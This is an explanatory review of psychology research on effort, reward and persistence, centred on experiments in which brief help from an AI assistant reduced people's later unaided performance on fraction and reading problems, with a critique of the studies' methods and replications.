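# Learned helplessness, learned industriousness and the loss of persistence after AI help

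## Basic ideas about reward, effort and persistence

Persistence, in psychology, means continuing to work on a task when it is hard or brings no reward. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people who had solved problems with an AI assistant for several minutes did worse once it was gone than people who had worked alone throughout. In most comparisons, they also gave up on more problems. Older research on effort may partly explain why a short period of help would make people quit sooner.

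That research rests largely on experiments with rats, schoolchildren and college students, and it has a vocabulary of its own.

### Reward and its withdrawal

Suppose a girl's grandfather gives her a biscuit for each page of sums she finishes. If the biscuits lead her to finish more pages on later evenings, they are *reinforcement*, an outcome that makes the behaviour it follows more likely. Praise would also be reinforcement if it had this effect, but biscuits would not be if she enjoyed them and did no more work than before. *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures to extinction* (Donoso, Packheiser and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the American psychologist B. F. Skinner.

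*Contingency* is the degree to which the outcome depends on what she does. If she gets a biscuit for every finished page and at no other time, the contingency is complete. If her grandfather gives her a biscuit every quarter of an hour whether or not she writes, it is zero, even though she may eat just as many. A common way to measure the cases in between is to subtract the chance of the outcome without the behaviour from the chance with it. If she gets a biscuit after nine pages in ten, but also on three idle evenings in ten, the contingency is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

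The biscuits are kept in a tin with a lid that pops when it opens. After some weeks, the pop alone may be enough to keep her going for another page. It has become a *secondary reinforcer*, something that is now rewarding because it has so often come with a reward. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* recounts an early demonstration by Skinner, who paired a clicking sound with food and found that the click then reinforced lever pressing when no food came. A secondary reinforcer can also stay rewarding after the original reward loses its appeal. *On the origin of the reward function* describes an experiment in which animals learned that a light meant food and then that a tone meant the light. When the experimenter made the food unappealing, the animals stopped responding to the light but went on responding to the tone. Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness applies the principle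 of secondary reinforcement to the feeling of effort.

One evening the tin is empty, and it stays empty. The girl does a few more pages, then fewer, then none. This decline of a behaviour after its reward stops is called *extinction*. It is closer to new learning than to forgetting, because the girl learns that finishing a page now brings nothing. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* stresses that such learning is tied to the place where it happened. If the biscuits had run out during a family holiday, she might well have started her sums again back at the kitchen table. *Minding the Gap* reports that the original habit spreads readily to new settings but its extinction does not. So a person who stops trying in one setting, after one kind of reward stops, may still try elsewhere.

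### Measuring persistence

Experimenters cannot observe persistence directly, so they measure behavior instead. With animals, they usually measure responses in extinction. For example, they stop giving a rat food for pressing a lever and record how long it keeps pressing.

A common way to measure persistence in people is to give them problems that have no solution and time how long they keep trying. In *Individual differences in exploration and persistence*, Dale, Sampers and colleagues (2018) gave students sets of three words and asked for a fourth that goes with all of them (for "plate, line, dog" the answer is "hot"). In three of the twelve sets, they had swapped one word so that no answer existed. A student's persistence score was the extra time they spent on those three sets.

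Another method offers a choice between hard and easy work. The psychologist Robert Eisenberger let schoolchildren choose ten times between copying nonsense words for a large payment and waiting, with nothing to do, for a small one. The score was the number of times a child chose to copy. *Learned Industriousness* (Eisenberger, 1992) reviews many of the experiments relevant here.

Each fraction problem in Liu and colleagues' experiments came with a "skip" button, and the *skip rate* is the share of problems that a participant skips. Liu and colleagues had told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty, so they treat a skip as a deliberate decision not to engage, and therefore as a measure of motivation and persistence "independent of ability".

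That seems too strong. Someone who can't see how to start a problem has more reason to skip it than someone who sees the first step, and a participant who types any number just to get to the next screen will be counted as persistent. Dale and colleagues also found that students with better working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind at once, spent longer on the unsolvable puzzles. The correlations were 0.36 and 0.48 on the two kinds of puzzle, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Time on a puzzle and skipping are different measures, but if ability affects one, it probably affects the other.

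Different measures of persistence also don't always correlate. Besides the word puzzles, the 93 students in the larger of Dale's two experiments did a set of visual puzzles, some of them impossible, and two games in which they could settle for a modest number of points or keep looking for more. Students who stuck with one kind of impossible puzzle tended to stick with the other (a correlation of 0.58), and students who searched longer in one game tended to search longer in the other (0.64). But persistence at the puzzles was unrelated to persistence in the games (correlations from −0.01 to 0.07). Dale and colleagues explain this by the different beliefs involved. Players in the games have to guess whether a better reward exists, which anyone could get by looking long enough, whereas students doing the puzzles assume that an answer exists and have to judge whether they can find it.

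Questionnaires are even worse measures of persistence. Grit scales ask people how far they persevere towards long-term goals, but *Grit Is Not Correlated with Time Spent Working on Anagram Problems* (Miller, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) found no correlation between grit scores and time spent on anagrams among 397 science and engineering students. *Non-Cognitive Measures Not Ready for Accountability*, an article in Education Next, describes a study its writer co-authored, in which students' grit scores were also unrelated to the time they spent on a challenging task and to the number of survey questions they left blank.

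Measures of persistence can also disagree for more ordinary reasons. If persistence is measured by time spent on a task, slow workers look persistent. Leaving an impossible puzzle early may be good judgement. People choose between an easy and a hard task before the work begins, so their choice measures willingness to start, which may differ from willingness to continue. If a study finds that AI help raises skip rates, further experiments are therefore needed to show how far the result extends to other kinds of giving up.

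### Transfer, yoked controls and Cohen's d

*Transfer* is the effect of training in one task on behaviour in a different task. In a 1967 experiment that Eisenberger reviews, Wenrich and colleagues gave some rats food for every trip down a runway and others food only after fifteen trips. All the rats then learned to press a lever, with food for each press. When the food stopped, the rats that had run fifteen trips per meal kept pressing longer. Liu's fraction experiments used the same kind of problem before and after the assistant was removed, so they show carry-over within a task. They did not test transfer, such as whether AI help with fractions would make people quit sooner on a crossword.

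In experiments on reward, if an animal that worked for food later behaves differently from an idle one that got none, the cause could be either the work or the food. Researchers can rule out the food by using a *yoked control*, a comparison subject that receives the same outcomes as its partner but does not earn them in the same way. In one of Eisenberger's experiments, a rat got food for every five round trips in a runway, while its yoked partner got free food in the runway at the same intervals, so the food could not explain any later difference between them.

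Yoking works with people too. Eisenberger and Leonard gave some college students difficult anagrams and paired each with a yoked student. The yoked student received an easy anagram whenever the partner had solved a difficult one, and an unsolvable one whenever the partner had failed. Both had the same run of successes and failures, but only the partner had succeeded by thinking hard. The famous helplessness experiments also depend on yoking, with electric shocks in place of food. Liu and colleagues had no yoked group. While the assistant was available, their AI group got more answers right than the unaided group and could do so with far less work, so we cannot tell from comparing those two groups alone which difference caused the later loss of persistence.

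*Cohen's d* expresses the size of a difference between two groups. It is the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the mean:

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation

In Liu's first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems on average and the unaided group 74%, a difference of 17 percentage points. The standard deviation across both groups was about 38 points, so the effect size d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, was roughly 0.45. The second experiment corrected a flaw in how the first had excluded participants, and the averages were 71% and 77%, a d of 0.20. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group beats a random member of the lower group about 64% of the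 time when d is 0.5 and 56% when it is 0.2, compared with 50% when the groups don't differ. An effect as small as 0.2 can still matter across millions of people, even though it can't be detected in any one person.

### What a fall in performance can mean

Students can leave a problem blank because they lack the skill, are less willing to try, or have a lower expectation of success. Suppose three students skip the same fraction problem. Anna never learned to find a common denominator, or has forgotten how. Ben could solve the problem in a minute but does not think it is worth the time. Carla could also solve it and would gladly spend the time, but she is sure she would get it wrong.

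*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) defines effort as what mediates between how well someone could perform and how well they actually perform. For example, someone who can do algebra may fail simple problems for lack of mental effort. This definition helps to distinguish Anna, who performs as well as she can, from Ben and Carla, who both perform below their ability, though for different reasons.

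In principle, an experimenter can tell the three cases apart. A bonus for correct answers should bring Ben back to work and do nothing for Anna. It may do little for Carla, since she does not expect to win it. Asking each of them beforehand how likely they are to succeed would identify Carla, if the experimenter also knew her actual ability. Most experiments neither offer a bonus nor ask about expectations, and outside the laboratory the causes reinforce one another, because a student who expects to fail practises less and so has more reason to expect failure. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Practice will help Anna but not Ben, and it will help Carla only if she notices that she is getting the answers right.

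### The law of less work

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull stated what became the standard view of effort. If two actions require different amounts of work, and both have brought the same reward equally often, an animal or person will "gradually learn to choose the less laborious" one. The evidence came from physical tasks, in which rats took the shorter of two runways or pressed the lighter of two levers.

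Psychologists long assumed that thinking follows the same law, but Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) could find no direct test of it, so they ran one and reported it in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*. Forty-three participants chose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a number, and its colour told the participant whether to judge if the number was below five or if it was even. The task usually stayed the same from card to card in one deck and usually changed in the other, which made the second deck more tiring. The experimenters did not mention this difference. Participants took the easier deck on 68% of trials, and 84% of them preferred it overall. They believed that the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they were not choosing the easier deck to leave early. The fourteen people who made more errors on the easier deck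 still chose it 80% of the time, so participants were not only avoiding mistakes.

Hull's law applies only when the rewards are equal, and Eisenberger points out that life seldom offers the same reward for two amounts of effort. More work usually brings more reward, and the law doesn't specify how much more is needed for the harder option to be chosen.

People don't always choose the easier option, even when the rewards seem equal. Liu and colleagues paid their participants the same amount whatever they answered, so skipping problems was an easier way to earn the same money. On a strict reading of Hull, everyone should have skipped every problem, but the unaided group in the first experiment skipped 11% of the final problems. Something besides money kept them working, perhaps only the wish to follow the instructions.

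Inzlicht and colleagues call the general puzzle the effort paradox. Mountaineers value a climb because it is hard. People will pay more for furniture they assembled themselves, and many animals will work for food even when identical food is freely available. Some people are more drawn to effort than others. Kührt, Graupner and colleagues (2023) note in *Cognitive effort investment* that people who say they enjoy thinking tend to choose harder tasks more often, contrary to Hull's law.

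People's willingness to make an effort also depends on the alternative. Wu and colleagues, in *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing*, found that people preferred easy mental arithmetic to hard, but preferred hard arithmetic to doing nothing. Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, gave the same students every pairing of these options and again found that the hard exercise was more popular when the alternative was doing nothing. The odds of choosing the harder option were about two and a half times higher in a bare laboratory room, without a phone, than at home. The students seem to have chosen it more to avoid boredom than because they enjoyed arithmetic.

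In a recent review, *Do people really avoid effort?*, André (2026) and several colleagues argue that people avoid wasted effort, and that effort itself is a neutral cost, like spending money, rather than something unpleasant. In Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion*, André supports this partly with the finding that ten-month-olds try harder after watching an adult persevere at something difficult. This shows that infants will exert effort, but they may still find it unpleasant. Kool's card decks don't settle the question either, because the extra work in the harder deck earned nothing and so was wasted by any definition. On the other side, Inzlicht and colleagues cite studies in which demanding tasks activated the frowning muscle, and others in which people gave up part of a reward to avoid effort.

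Whether experience can change how unpleasant effort feels may matter more for the effects of AI help than whether effort starts out unpleasant. Eisenberger criticized the mathematical models of his day for treating the aversiveness of effort as fixed. In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) agree with him and extend the idea to chatbots. They argue that people come to value work when working itself brings reward, that easy results disrupt this process, and that the less people like effort, the more they will rely on chatbots. Their article is a commentary and reports no original experiment.

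## What happened when AI help was taken away

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 participants in all, whereas the commentary by Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht presents no new data. They posted their paper in April 2026 and have revised it several times. The October version differs from the original in some of its figures and wording.

### How the experiments worked

In each experiment, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or with an AI assistant. The AI group saw a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-5 beside each problem. The researchers had given the model every problem and its solution, so a participant who asked for the answer got it at once. They encouraged people to use the assistant, and in the second and third experiments they added that people could ask it for "hints, answers, or solutions".

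After a run of these problems, the chat window disappeared without warning, and three test problems followed. The instructions at the start had mentioned that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones, so the removal can't have been a complete surprise. Participants received fixed pay, and there was no penalty for skipping a problem.

Experiment 1 used twelve practice problems with fractions, starting with 3/5 + 1/4 and getting harder. Only the AI group lost a tool when the test began, so losing a familiar tool might have put people off, whether or not it was AI. In Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues therefore gave the unaided group a sidebar too, with worked examples of adding, multiplying and dividing fractions, and removed it at the same time as the assistant. Everyone also did a pretest of three easy problems alone before the eleven practice problems.

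In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was also a practice problem. The unaided group had already attempted it, whereas someone in the AI group may only have copied the answer. This could support the rival explanation that AI users simply missed some practice.

Experiment 3 used reading comprehension questions in the style of the SAT, an American college admissions test. Participants read two short texts that disagreed, for instance about whether video game tournaments are a sport, and chose which of four replies the second writer would make to the first. They answered five of these questions with or without the assistant and then three alone. The session took about 13 minutes. People can give up on a multiple-choice question by clicking any answer, so Liu and colleagues counted every answer given in under five seconds, too little time to read the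 texts, as a skip.

### Results and missing participants

The AI group solved fewer test problems in all three experiments. It also skipped more of them, although the difference in skipping in Experiment 2 could have been due to chance.

| Experiment | Task | Solved, AI group | Solved, unaided group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, unaided group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
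| 2 | Fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Skipped problems count as unsolved, so each gap in solving includes the gap in skipping.

Outside fractions, the evidence for reduced persistence comes from the reading experiment and consists of roughly eighteen extra skips in the AI group. Cohen's d was 0.42 for both solving and skipping, but the number of skips was small. The 85 people in the AI group together skipped about 20 of 255 test problems, while the 83 people in the unaided group skipped two or three.

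Experiment 1 shows the largest loss in performance but is the least trustworthy of the three experiments. Liu and colleagues excluded 6 of the 191 people in the AI group but 43 of the 163 in the unaided group. Random assignment makes two groups comparable, but they stop being comparable if many more people then leave one of them. Experiment 1 had no pretest, so a screen for ability could only use problems on which the AI group had help. Such a screen would exclude weak solvers in the unaided group but keep equally weak solvers who had an assistant.

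If everyone Liu and colleagues excluded would have solved a third of the test problems, including them would cut the gap between the groups from 17 percentage points to about 7, close to the 6 points found in Experiment 2. Nobody knows how those people would have done, but Experiment 2 is the better guide to the size of the effect on fractions.

Experiments 2 and 3 also lost somewhat more people from the AI group than from the unaided group, and the October version includes checks on whether this explains the results. For Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues looked only at participants who had solved all three pretest problems, which left about 140 in each group. The AI group still solved fewer of the test problems (78% against 85%). It skipped 7% and the unaided group 5%, again a difference that chance could easily produce. For Experiment 3, they removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group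 to equalize the group sizes. The AI group still solved fewer problems (78% against 89%) and skipped more (6% against 1%), though removing two people is a mild test.

### Direct answers and hints

After Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant. Of those who replied, 61% had used it to get answers, 27% had used it for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. The people who asked for answers did worse on the test than everyone else, including the unaided group, and worse than they had done on the pretest.

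Asking for answers may not have caused the worse results, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have differed from the start. Their decline from the pretest doesn't prove that asking was the cause, because the test was harder. Each pretest problem took one operation, such as 2/3 × 1/2, while two of the three test problems took two or more. Someone weak at fractions could pass the pretest, ask for answers once the problems became difficult, and then fail the test because of the same weakness.

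There is good evidence that less confident people ask for more answers. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar fraction experiment and asked participants how confident they were of doing the task without AI. The less confident requested complete answers far more often and did worse on the unaided test, as did people who said they enjoyed thinking less. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which used logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. But participants again chose whether to ask, so the help may not have caused the difference.

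If the assistant harmed only the people who used it for answers, the overall loss of 6 points in Experiment 2 would mean a loss of about 10 points for them (6 divided by 0.61). To test this, researchers would have to assign the kind of help at random. Bastani and colleagues came close to doing this in an experiment in high-school mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the experiment had roughly 1,000 students, and those who practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than students without it and 17% worse on the exam. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the tutor designed to guide students avoided most of the harm. This makes it more plausible that direct answers also cause some of the loss in Liu's experiments, at least the part that comes from learning less.

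*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed study of what people type to an assistant. Participants played the final moves of board games against a computer. In the first game, Connect Four, 139 people played one position with an assistant and another alone. Those who did well alone had more often explained their own thinking to the assistant. The researchers then tested for the same pattern in Othello.

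In the Othello study, 111 people played one position with help from GPT-5.5, which the researchers had told the best next move, and then played two similar positions alone. Players who asked outright for moves more often tended to do better with the assistant (a correlation of 0.38) and worse without it (−0.22). Those who thought aloud more tended to play better afterwards (0.36), though thinking aloud was unrelated to the assisted score. One player asked "Where?!" and then "now?" four times in a 68-second conversation. That player narrowly won the assisted game with 33 discs but averaged 24 in the games alone. Another player, who asked whether edge squares are generally better than middle ones, lost the assisted game badly with 19 discs but then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study.

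These are also correlations, and people who think aloud may simply pay more attention to the board. Li and colleagues tested whether three signs of skill from before the assistant was available, including whether a player's first move was correct, explained the pattern. None did, but they predicted later play poorly even among people who never had an assistant, so the test could easily have missed a real difference in ability.

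Another 100 people played all three Othello positions without AI. In the last two games, the AI group averaged a quarter of a disc more than this group, a negligible difference. Players who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages averaged 1.8 discs more than the group without AI, and even the players who asked for moves most often did not do reliably worse than that group. In Othello, then, asking for answers seems to have kept players from improving more than it made them worse. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues had screened out skilled players, so most participants had little ability to lose, whereas most of Liu's participants had presumably learned fractions at school. Li and colleagues did not measure skipping or giving up.

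### Attempts to repeat the result

Maier and colleagues come closest to an independent replication. They used the fraction task from Liu's experiments and registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data in August 2026. Participants did ten practice problems and then six test problems alone. Those who had practised with an ordinary assistant scored 62% on the test on average, compared with 65% for those who had practised without one. The difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced it.

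This is weaker evidence against Liu's result than it may seem. The difference is a d of about 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from about −0.14 to 0.32. That range includes the d of 0.20 from Experiment 2 but not the d of 0.45 from Experiment 1. With about 140 people in each of these two groups, the study had only an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.20.

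Maier's study also differed from the other in ways that should have reduced any harm. Its assistant gave guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the complete answer. Only 39% of the people with the ordinary assistant asked for one, and 31% did not use the assistant at all. People with an assistant were told in advance that the test would be unaided, which gave them a reason to practise, and everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem. Maier and colleagues think the need to ask explicitly may explain why they found no significant harm. They did not measure skipping, so the study provides little evidence about persistence. People gave similar ratings of the mental effort the test required, averaging 7.8 on a nine-point scale after practice with the assistant and 7.6 after practice without it.

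An open rerun on the web uses Liu's problems and instructions. Half the participants also do a short exercise on learning from mistakes, to test whether a few minutes of encouragement protects their persistence. The results page, *Persistence Study Results*, describes the rerun as a demonstration and "not a serious replication".

Other experiments have measured unaided work after AI help with different tasks, and the results vary widely. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them. Shen and Tamkin had software engineers learn an unfamiliar code library, and those with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards (d = 0.74). Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a supervised experiment with 211 people: access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were greatest among people who had the assistant explain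 concepts. People who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they no longer had access, although here too they had chosen how to use it.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also reports no harm from earlier AI use, and finds that participants with less education did slightly better on follow-up questions if they had used AI. But the questions were about the task they had just finished, so people could answer them by remembering what the assistant had told them, which is much easier than solving a new problem.

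Together, these studies suggest that some kinds of AI help don't damage later work. Damage is more likely when the assistant does the part of the task that people are later tested on. There is far less evidence about persistence, because most of these experiments recorded how well people did and not whether they stopped trying.

### Motivation and boredom

Suqing Wu and several colleagues asked people how they felt when they returned to working alone, in four experiments with about 3,500 participants published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. The tasks resembled office work, such as writing an email, a Facebook post or a performance review. Some people used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. Among those who had to go back to working alone, intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake, fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20%, according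 to Braun's (2025) Fortune article, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*.

The researchers' explanation is that people who don't feel fully in charge of a piece of work lose their connection to it. For example, a manager who has a chatbot write an employee's performance review doesn't need to think about the employee. If this also happened in Liu's experiments, it could explain some of the skipping, since a bored participant who gets paid anyway has little reason to start another fraction problem.

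The boredom finding doesn't establish that Wu's participants tried less hard, because boredom is a self-reported feeling and bored people often carry on. A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes, gave some of its 117 participants ChatGPT for an essay and found no detectable difference in intrinsic motivation. Tracking data showed that people with ChatGPT monitored their own work less. With so few participants, Fan and colleagues could have missed a modest drop in motivation, but it would be premature to treat a drop in motivation as a general result of using AI.

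### How long the effect lasts

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the assistant away. They say they don't know whether the loss would last for hours or days, or whether months of daily use would make it larger or smaller. Someone who skips a fraction problem one minute after losing an assistant may be briefly annoyed, and could be back to normal a few hours later. Liu and colleagues' warning that the effects of daily use may be "profound and difficult to reverse" is therefore a conjecture, and they make it conditional on the findings holding over longer periods.

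The longer studies concern skill rather than persistence. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a study in which some students training at a game could call on AI help whenever they wanted. These students learned less than the others, and the difference remained weeks after training ended. In interviews, they said they knew that overusing the help would hurt their learning, but they used it anyway when they reached a difficult position. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, most of the benefit from AI access remained a week later, so gains can last as well as losses.

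*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a study by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After the students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their scores on closed-book exams fell. They were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences may have contributed. Even if AI caused the whole decline in exam scores, it could mean that students had learned less or that they had become quicker to give up.

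### The facts to be explained

Liu and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. Fast answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that ordinary work feels slow and tiring, and people who never struggle alone may not find out what they can do. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Skinner's AI*, the only published critique to dispute this interpretation, argues that there is nothing new to explain, because behaviour usually declines when a reward stops. The post does not dispute the data, but it does not explain why working on fractions, which the assistant had never rewarded, should decline along with asking for answers.

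Any explanation, old or new, has to fit these facts:

- The loss appeared within minutes. Five reading problems with an assistant were enough, and the difference showed in the next three.
- It was small to medium in size. The d for solving was 0.20 in the sounder fraction experiment and 0.42 in reading. In every experiment the AI group still solved more than half of the test problems, so an explanation that predicts general collapse predicts too much.
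- It occurred in both fractions and reading comprehension. Forgetting how to find a common denominator can't explain the reading result.
- In Experiment 2, the loss in performance was concentrated among people who used the assistant for direct answers, though their own choice of how to use it may account for some of this.
- The overall difference in skipping in Experiment 2, the largest of the three, was only 3 percentage points and could be chance. An explanation that relies entirely on people giving up has to account for why they did so clearly in reading and so little here.

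## How people weigh effort against reward

Any explanation of why people skip problems has to say what changed in their decision to try. In its simplest form, a person attempts a problem if

p × V − C > A

where p is the chance of success they expect, V is what success is worth to them, C is how costly the effort feels, and A is the value of skipping.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone looking at a fraction problem expects to solve it four times in five (p = 0.8). A right answer is worth 1 to them, the work costs 0.5, and skipping is worth 0.1 because it brings the end of the session closer. Trying is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is more than 0.1, so they try. A change in any one of the four terms is enough to make them skip:

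| Change | Value of trying | Value of skipping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | Try |
| p falls from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.10 | Skip |
| C rises from 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Skip |
| V falls from 1 to 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.10 | Skip |
| A rises from 0.1 to 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Skip |

An experimenter sees the same click on the skip button in the last four rows, but the psychological explanations for it differ. According to learned industriousness, C may rise because effort feels worse to people who have stopped earning rewards by it. Learned helplessness lowers p, because people come to believe that nothing they do will work. Doubt about one's own ability also lowers p, though the person may still think somebody else could solve the problem. Lost practice lowers p as well, and in that case the pessimism is correct. The end of an easy reward may lower V, if a right answer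 that takes three minutes seems a poor return after answers that took three seconds.

The inequality has four adjustable terms, so it can fit any decision after the fact. This makes it more a way of describing decisions than a theory. Researchers can test it only if they measure one of the terms separately, or change one and hold the others constant.

It is also a simplified version of the *expected value of control* theory, which Amitai Shenhav and colleagues published in 2013. "Control" means keeping one's attention and thinking on a task despite habit and distraction. According to the theory, for each possible amount of effort, the brain estimates how likely each outcome is, multiplies each probability by the value of that outcome, adds up the results and subtracts a penalty for the effort. The person then exerts the amount with the highest total.

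In the invented units above, a quick glance at the problem might give p = 0.3 for an effort of 0.15, a net value of 0.15. Working it through once gives a net value of 0.3, as before. Working it through and checking it twice might give p = 0.9 for an effort of 0.7, a net value of 0.2. So the person works it through once. If they came to find effort more unpleasant, they might glance at the problem and guess instead of skipping it, which would usually not show up in a skip rate.

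An older theory, motivational intensity theory, predicts when people stop trying. As David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) summarize it in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, effort rises with difficulty as long as success seems possible and worth the effort, then collapses. In one experiment they cite, Richter and colleagues gave people a mental task at one of four levels of difficulty and recorded how strongly the heart and blood vessels responded. The response grew from low to moderate to high difficulty, but people given the impossible version did not exert themselves. If the theory is right, after a slight fall in p or V people would still try easy problems but would abandon the ones they were only just willing to try.

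### Putting a price on effort

*Effort discounting* is the fall in a reward's subjective value as the effort needed to get it rises. Researchers describe it with curves, two of which are common:

Hyperbolic: SV = R / (1 + kE)

Parabolic: SV = R − kE²

SV is the subjective value of the offer, R is the reward, and E is the effort on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Computational modelling reveals distinct patterns of cognitive and physical motivation*, k is a number fitted to each person, and a higher k means effort deters that person more.

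With k set at 1 in the hyperbolic formula and 5 in the parabolic one, maximum effort halves the value of a $10 reward to $5 in both. On the hyperbolic curve, the first fifth of the effort takes $1.67 off the value and the last fifth takes off $0.56. On the parabolic curve, the first fifth takes off $0.20 and the last fifth $1.80. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying subjective valuation of effort costs* describes the same contrast, with added effort mattering most at low levels on the hyperbolic curve and at high levels on the parabolic one. If mental work follows the hyperbolic curve, going from an effortless answer to a little thinking is the step people feel most. If it follows the parabolic curve, people who have become more averse to effort should still do the easy problems and skip the hard ones.

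The formulas also differ on whether the value lost to effort depends on the reward. The parabolic formula, like the inequality, subtracts the same amount whatever the reward. The hyperbolic formula subtracts a share of the reward, so maximum effort takes $5 off a $10 reward and $10 off a $20 reward. There is some evidence that people's estimates of effort also depend on the reward. In *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions*, 46 people saw treadmill routes paired at random with sums of money and estimated how much energy each route would take. They gave higher estimates when the pay was higher.

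*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that people were more willing to work for the answer to a trivia question when they were more curious about it, but that a longer or harder search did not make them less curious. People can evidently still want an answer that they are not prepared to work for.

Researchers have not settled which curve best describes how effort reduces a reward's value. In *Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes*, Białaszek, Marcowski and Ostaszewski (2017) compared seven formulas on data from 114 people. Of the formulas with one fitted number, an exponential curve explained the most variance. Like the hyperbolic curve, it falls fastest at the start. A power function with two fitted numbers did better. In *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort*, an S-shaped curve correctly predicted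 84% of choices about physical effort, compared with 77% for the hyperbolic curve.

In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) measured how averse each person was to effort, without choosing a curve, by finding the pay at which an easy and a hard task were equally attractive. They used the n-back, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each matches the letter n places earlier. The 1-back is easy, while the 4-back requires holding a string of letters in mind and updating it every few seconds.

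After practising every level, participants chose between repeating a hard level for $2.00 and repeating the 1-back for less, starting at $1.00. The offer for the 1-back fell each time they chose it and rose each time they chose the hard level, and each adjustment was half the size of the one before. For example, someone who takes the 1-back at $1.00 is next offered $0.50 for it. If they choose the 4-back over that offer, and again when the offer rises to $0.75, $0.88, $0.94 and $0.97, the procedure ends after six choices at about $0.98. For this person, doing the 4-back for $2.00 is worth the same as doing the 1-back for $0.98, so they would give up $1.02 to avoid the extra effort.

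That was the average among the 25 younger adults. Among 25 adults aged 63 to 88, $2.00 for the 4-back was worth only $0.40, a cost of $1.60. The choices were real, since participants then repeated one of their chosen options for the money. They were paid for keeping up their effort, not for correct answers, so expecting to do badly gave them no financial reason to refuse a harder level. Harder levels were still worth less after the researchers accounted for each person's accuracy and speed. Individual choices ranged from taking the easy task every time to taking the hard one every time.

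Running the same procedure before and after a period of AI help would show directly whether C had risen, but Liu and colleagues did not use it. The nearest evidence comes from Maier and colleagues, whose participants found the unaided test about equally effortful whether or not they had practised with an assistant. This is slight evidence against a change in C, though participants rated how much effort the test took rather than how much they minded the effort.

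### Choosing the easier task

People also avoid mental effort when nobody draws their attention to it. In the card-deck experiment by Kool and colleagues, twelve participants said they had never noticed any difference between the decks, even after the experimenters described it. They had still chosen the easier deck 71% of the time.

Five more sets of experiments tested whether the preference was general and what caused it. In one, 24 people responded to letters under a rule that changed either once or five times in each block of six trials. They showed no preference at first, but by the third of seven five-minute runs they clearly favoured the blocks with fewer changes, which they chose 64% of the time over the whole session. In another, 16 people checked two-digit subtractions. Choosing one symbol on the screen brought up problems like 58 − 23, and choosing the other brought up problems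 like 53 − 28, which require borrowing from the tens. They chose the easy problems 73% of the time, and none of the 16 reliably preferred the hard ones.

A few people in the early experiments seemed to prefer the harder option. Kool and colleagues suspected that these people were really choosing a colour or side of the screen they liked, so they gave new participants eight pairs of options in succession, each with a different look and position. None of the new participants strongly preferred the harder option.

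Among 19 people, those who slowed down more when they switched tasks in a preliminary test later avoided switching more (a correlation of 0.54). The sample is small, but the result makes sense, since a task takes more effort for someone who is bad at it. If the AI group in Liu's experiments had become slower at fractions, they could therefore have skipped more problems even if their attitude to effort had not changed.

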